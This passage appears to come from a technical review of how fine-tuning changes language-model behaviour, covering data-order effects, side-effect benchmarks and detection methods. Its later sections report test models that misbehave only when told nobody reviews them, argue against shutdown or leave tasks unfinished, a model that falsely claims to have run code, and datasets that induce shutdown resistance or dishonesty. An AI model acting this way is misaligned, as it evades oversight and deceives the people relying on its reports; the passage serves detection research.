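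The result warrants caution because the sample is small and Wang, the only author, says that AI systems did much of the analysis and implementation. He repeated other parts of the work with three runs each of an image classifier and an image generator, but he did not repeat the search for matched states or the test of history. The code and records are public, so an independent team could check the result.

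The two nanoGPT results are compatible because they rest on different measurements of the model's present state. A loss or an accuracy leaves out most of that state, so a fact about the past can easily add information, as the training step did for 801-30B-A3B. Hofmann and Mäder's baseline already included the number of updates and hundreds of other measurements, so the rest of the history had much less to add.

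### When the path changes the model

A system is hysteretic if its final state depends on the route it took as well as on its final settings. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for hysteresis in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The setting β controls the trade-off between learning these preferences and staying close to the original model. Pollanen describes a higher β as stronger pressure to learn the preferences, although in the usual derivation a higher β keeps the model closer to the original.

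He trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, along two paths. Path A used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. Path B used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. The scores below are averages over five seeds, and a positive score means the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Skill | Path A | Path B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
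| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β caused damage that persisted after β returned to 0.01. But Path B also had twice as many training steps, which could have caused the decline. A third path with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate these explanations. The tests are also small, with only three questions for logic, four for format and two for false claims. None of the p-values would be below 0.05 if corrected for the three comparisons.

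Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that knowing a model's training history improves a forecast. The two models ended with the same β but different weights, and a developer could detect the difference by running the logic questions. Pollanen trained neither model further, so the experiment can't show whether training history would help predict their later learning once their present scores are known.

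The order of the data can change a model even when the total training is the same. Take one weight, w = 0, and a learning rate of η = 0.1. Dataset A has the loss ½(w − 1)² and dataset B has the loss 2(w + 1)². One update on A followed by one on B moves the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.34. In the opposite order, it moves to −0.4 and then to −0.26. For small updates in a network with many weights, the difference is approximately

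θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² · (H_B · g_A − H_A · g_B)

where θ_AB is the list of weights after training on A and then B, g is the gradient on each dataset at the start, and H is the curvature. In the example, this gives 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 4) = −0.08, which is exactly the difference between −0.34 and −0.26.

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, used this formula to work out the training order from the weights. He trained copies of four language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on pairs of subjects such as code and news, in both orders, using one update per subject. Given both final models, the formula correctly matched each to its training order in 66 of 72 cases. Given only one final model, as a developer would usually have, it was right 78% of the time for one of the four language models and no better than chance for the others.

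The trace also faded quickly. Sweeney trained 20 pairs of models on a third subject for up to sixteen more updates. Among the 18 pairs that began with the expected difference, a median of 27% of it remained after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. These figures measure the difference in the weights, so they don't establish how long the training order would affect a model's behaviour.

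Order matters more when the optimiser uses momentum. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that the effect of reordering the same data is then generally proportional to η instead of η². With the momentum formula above, a gradient that arrives at step r of K has had a share 1 − 0.9^(K − r + 1) of its full effect by the end. Over 16 steps, this share is 81.5% for the first gradient and 10% for the last. The rest is still in the optimiser's running average, so someone who saves the complete state doesn't need a record of the order.

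A record of past training also can't remove the uncertainty about the order of future data. Sweeney fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random orders of each. At the highest learning rate, the mixtures differed in loss by 0.00127 on average, while the order of the data caused a standard deviation of 0.00422. A comparison using one random order of each mixture ranked the mixtures incorrectly 43.7% of the time. By his formula, a developer would need about 173 runs of each mixture for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

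A stored model can contain detectable information about its past training. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell whether a fact came from the first or the last set. Its accuracy was above 90%, even for people whose facts were left out of the classifier's training. After 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, a newly trained classifier was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier needs examples whose training order is already known, so a developer who downloads a model with no training record couldn't use this method directly.

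## Forecasting changes in behaviours that were not trained

The forecasts so far concern one outcome at a time, such as a mathematics score after RL. But training on one task also changes how a model behaves on others. A run that improves the target score can leave the model worse at refusing dangerous requests, keeping to a format or remembering what a user asked for earlier. If x is the behavioural profile before training and x′ the profile after it, the full outcome is the vector

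Δ = x′ − x

One entry of Δ is the gain on the trained skill, and the others are side effects. A measurement that is enough to forecast one entry may be useless for forecasting another.

Here is an invented model before and after fine-tuning on legal questions:

| Measurement | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions (trained) | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| General knowledge | 70 | 71 | +1 |
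| Refusing unsafe requests | 90 | 86 | −4 |
| Questions in other languages | 58 | 49 | −9 |
| Average | 67 | 67 | 0 |

The average does not show either loss. When the change is split into level and shape, the level term is 0 and the shape term is 144 + 1 + 16 + 81 = 242. A developer who tested only legal questions and general knowledge would see two improvements and no reason for concern.

### Which behaviours change most

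Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured side effects like these with 28 benchmarks, which they divided into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning and coping with reworded questions or other languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it includes, and how long and how heavily formatted its responses are.
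- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, uses tools, cites sources and keeps to what was agreed earlier in a conversation.

They took seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that could already follow instructions, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them on legal or medical data. They used instruction tuning (a form of SFT), DPO (training on pairs of better and worse answers), or one followed by the other. They report each result as a percentage of the starting value.

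After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions. Its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. The table shows some average changes for each family after instruction tuning on legal data:

| Behaviour | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
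| Use of formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of the expected content | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Knowledge and skills declined less than most default behaviours, by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma. Some large losses were specific to certain model families. Llama's performance in other languages fell by up to 29.4%, while Gemma's hardly changed.

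Not every change is harmful; a law firm, for example, may prefer shorter answers. The largest fall, 54.9% for Gemma, was in how often the model tried to respond after the researchers cut the last 100 tokens, including the question, from a long prompt. A model that declines to respond when the question is missing may be behaving sensibly. Percentage changes also make weak models look less stable, because a loss of 5 points is 6% of a score of 80 but 25% of a score of 20.

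DPO changed the models much less than instruction tuning did. When Thede and colleagues matched the two methods for number of examples, subject mix, learning rate and batch size, the average decline was 2.71% with DPO and 12.66% with instruction tuning. One likely reason is that DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. In its standard form, the loss for a pair of answers is

−log σ(β · m)

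where m is how much more the model has come to favour the better answer than the frozen copy does. The strength of the push on the weights is proportional to σ(−β · m), which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 when β · m reaches 3. Instruction tuning keeps making every token of the example answers more likely, so the model also learns their length and layout.

DPO's smaller side effects don't simply mean that it taught the models less. In five of the seven models in the main experiments, it improved the score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, more than instruction tuning did. But instruction tuning did better on a medical test about cause and effect in all seven, so the better method depends partly on the skill the developer wants to train.

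Running DPO after instruction tuning reversed some of the losses. Llama's decline in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage rose from 14.1% below the starting value to 4.8% above it. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score may come from superficial changes such as padding. In a small test of GRPO on three models, the average decline was about 4%, but Llama got noticeably worse at following instructions and producing valid formats.

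These results suggest that side effects are hard to forecast from simple facts about a model or its data. Larger models were not consistently more stable, and replacing the legal data with general data reduced some losses and increased others. One side effect also poorly predicts another, so a developer has to test each behaviour that matters. Across models, subjects and training methods, the rank correlation between changes in two behaviours had a median magnitude of 0.21, which means the ranking of one change typically accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the ranking of another.

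Limiting side effects can also limit plasticity. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones and training only a small set of added weights both protected other behaviours, but the models gained less on the legal tasks.

### Learning speed as a sign of hidden behaviour

A profile can only include behaviours that the tests bring out, and some models misbehave only in situations that no tester thinks to create. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for such tendencies by training a model on overt examples of the suspected behaviour and measuring how readily the model adopted it.

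They first built five test models from Qwen3-8B, each with one hidden behaviour:

- agreeing with faulty reasoning
- leaving out obvious risks
- finishing only part of a task
- arguing against being shut down
- recommending quick fixes that cause harm later

Each model behaved this way only when its instructions said that nobody would review its responses. Five control models learned to behave well whatever their instructions. The researchers then tried ten ways of prompting the models to reveal the behaviour, such as writing the start of a bad answer for them. The test models and controls misbehaved at indistinguishable rates.

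For the probe, the researchers gave each test model and its control 100 updates on 450 examples of the behaviour, without any statement about review. They updated only a randomly chosen fraction of the trainable weights, from 0.1% to 50%. At 5%, all five test models showed more of the behaviour than their controls. Neither model in a pair learned anything when too few weights were updated, and both learned the behaviour fully when too many were.

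The most useful fraction varied from case to case:

| Models | Behaviour | Fractions that separated them well |
|---|---|---|
| Five test models and controls | All except unfinished tasks | 3–10% |
| Five test models and controls | Unfinished tasks | 10–50% |
| Seven models from AuditBench, a collection made by other researchers | Various | 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B compared with Qwen and OLMo models | Expressing distress after several turns | 15–25% |

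Testing the method on deliberately built models may make it look better than it is. Each test model had trained on more than 7,000 examples, many of them showing the exact behaviour that the probe later taught. Such training may leave a stronger trace than a tendency that arises by accident. Each control had trained on only about half as many examples, so a test model might also have learned faster for reasons unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

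Another experiment makes that second explanation less likely. Kane and colleagues trained every test model on examples of all five behaviours. With 5% of the weights, four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as fully as with all the weights, but not the other behaviours. The exception was the model that left tasks unfinished, which none of the five models learned to do easily. The AuditBench results add some independent support, because the probe's examples were related to the hidden behaviours but not identical to them. However, the researchers had selected AuditBench models in which the behaviour was already fairly clear.

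The most relevant evidence comes from tendencies that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run, but the researchers' ordinary test prompts never brought this out. They compared the behaviour after training a fraction of the weights with the behaviour after training all of them:

R = score with fraction p / score with all weights

At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search of prompts had not found in this model.

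Fast learning doesn't prove that a model has a hidden tendency, because some behaviours may be easier to learn than others. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a real tendency. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't show what triggers the behaviour.

### Forecasting side effects from the training data

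Another approach is to check training data for possible side effects before using it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Data to Behavior*, using data that gives a model a preference the text never mentions. For example, fine-tuning on some text that seems unrelated to pandas can make a model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. Keyword searches and GPT-4o's reading of the data both failed to detect the problem.

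Their method, MDF, changes no weights. The model reads each training example, and the researchers record its internal activations at the last token. They average these over n examples to get one vector per layer, h = (1/n) · Σ hᵢ. They then ask the model test questions while adding the vector to its activations:

new activation = a + α · h

Here a is the ordinary activation and α sets the strength of the addition. The share of responses that show the preference is the forecast. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

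| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast rises for pandas and Reagan were almost the same (12.4 and 12.6 points), but the actual rises were 16.6 and 89.0 points. The forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. The average error over the four preferences was 40.5 points, only slightly better than the 46.0 points from assuming that training changes nothing.

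How the researchers chose α may explain the New York error. They tried values from 0 to 8 and took the "best result", which appears, from their published figures, to mean the highest rate. The model is unchanged at α = 0, so a forecast chosen this way can never be below the starting rate. The fall in the preference for New York probably also had little to do with any hidden signal, since fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced that preference to 0.8%.

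Errors of this size make the forecasts unsafe for approving a dataset. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast for pandas was 23.20% and the actual rate was 63.40%. A developer who accepted rates up to 30% would have approved the dataset and got a rate more than twice that limit. A forecast rise is a good reason to test further, but a small forecast rise is little evidence that the actual rise will be small.

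The forecasts for unsafe responses had smaller errors, but the changes were smaller too. Across four datasets, the average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for assuming no change. The forecasts also ranked the datasets badly. Training on secure code led to the most unsafe responses (47.85%, up from 40.75%), but its forecast was the third highest of the four.

On Qwen3-14B with the panda data, MDF took 449 seconds of GPU time, while fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds (42 minutes). For a run this short, a developer would do better to train a copy and test it. The saving matters more for large runs, but Wang and colleagues tested only small ones, with datasets made up entirely of biased examples. They expect the task to be harder when biased examples are mixed with ordinary data.

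### How well readers of the data foresee side effects

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether experts and AI models can predict the side effects of training on a dataset by reading it. They cite a case in which a business-skills dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. To study many more cases, they built programs to search for ordinary-looking datasets that cause one of eight target behaviours, such as acting distressed, resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the 19th century.

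The search produced 6,575 datasets that increased the target behaviour in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, typically with about 150 examples each. One contains everyday questions with nothing about distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of these datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They excluded four participants who failed an attention check. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same task on the same 64 datasets. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so the results depend on whether any of these counts as a correct answer or only the target:

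| Judge | Any behaviour the dataset caused | Target behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did better than the researchers, but the 86% figure is less impressive than it looks. When the model didn't choose the target, it usually chose resisting shutdown, a behaviour that 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time would have been right about as often as the researchers.

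The judges had an easier task than a developer would, because they knew that every dataset had a side effect and had a list of eight to choose from. But the task was also harder, because the search selected for datasets whose effects were hard to foresee. The results therefore show that someone reading the data can miss a real problem, but not how often this would happen with ordinary training data.

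Side effects often carried over to other models. When Ye and colleagues trained five other Llama and Qwen models on the datasets, 72% of them significantly increased the target behaviour in all five models. Much of the effect must therefore come from the data, and a profile of the starting model can't reveal it. But the model still matters, especially for the effects that are hardest to predict. Three AI judges had tried to identify each dataset's target behaviour. Where none succeeded, only 53% of the datasets affected all five models, compared with 84% where the judges did succeed.

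### What to test before and after training

A profile taken before training should include every behaviour whose loss would make the developer reject the finished model, even if it is unrelated to the planned training. Without a starting value, the developer can't tell whether training caused a problem or the model already had it. The CapTrack results suggest including refusals of both unsafe and harmless requests, performance in the users' languages, completeness, and consistency over several turns. Response length and formatting are also worth recording, each with a preferred range.

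The developer should decide in advance how much each behaviour may decline, so that a gain on the target skill can't compensate for an unacceptable loss elsewhere. Measuring the whole profile before and after a short training probe may reveal some side effects early. But none of these four projects tested how well a short probe forecasts the side effects of a full run, so the finished model still needs testing even if the probe reveals none. If the developer suspects a particular hidden tendency and has a suitable control, the limited-parameter method is worth trying before the main run.

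Other changes can be found only after fine-tuning. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes models in which training on documents had linked two behaviours, but the link was not visible until later fine-tuning on one also brought out the other. The paper also cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues, who prepared a model so that harmful behaviour would emerge only after someone else fine-tuned it. An ordinary behavioural profile of either model before fine-tuning could look normal.

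The developer has to test the exact model that people will use, because Ye and colleagues found that some side effects didn't return when they repeated the training. These tests should include varied prompts unrelated to the training data, and enough of them to catch rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of responses, the developer needs 299 independent responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If none of the 299 shows the behaviour, the rate is probably below 1% on prompts of that kind. The rate could still be much higher on other kinds of prompts, as it was for the test models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers.
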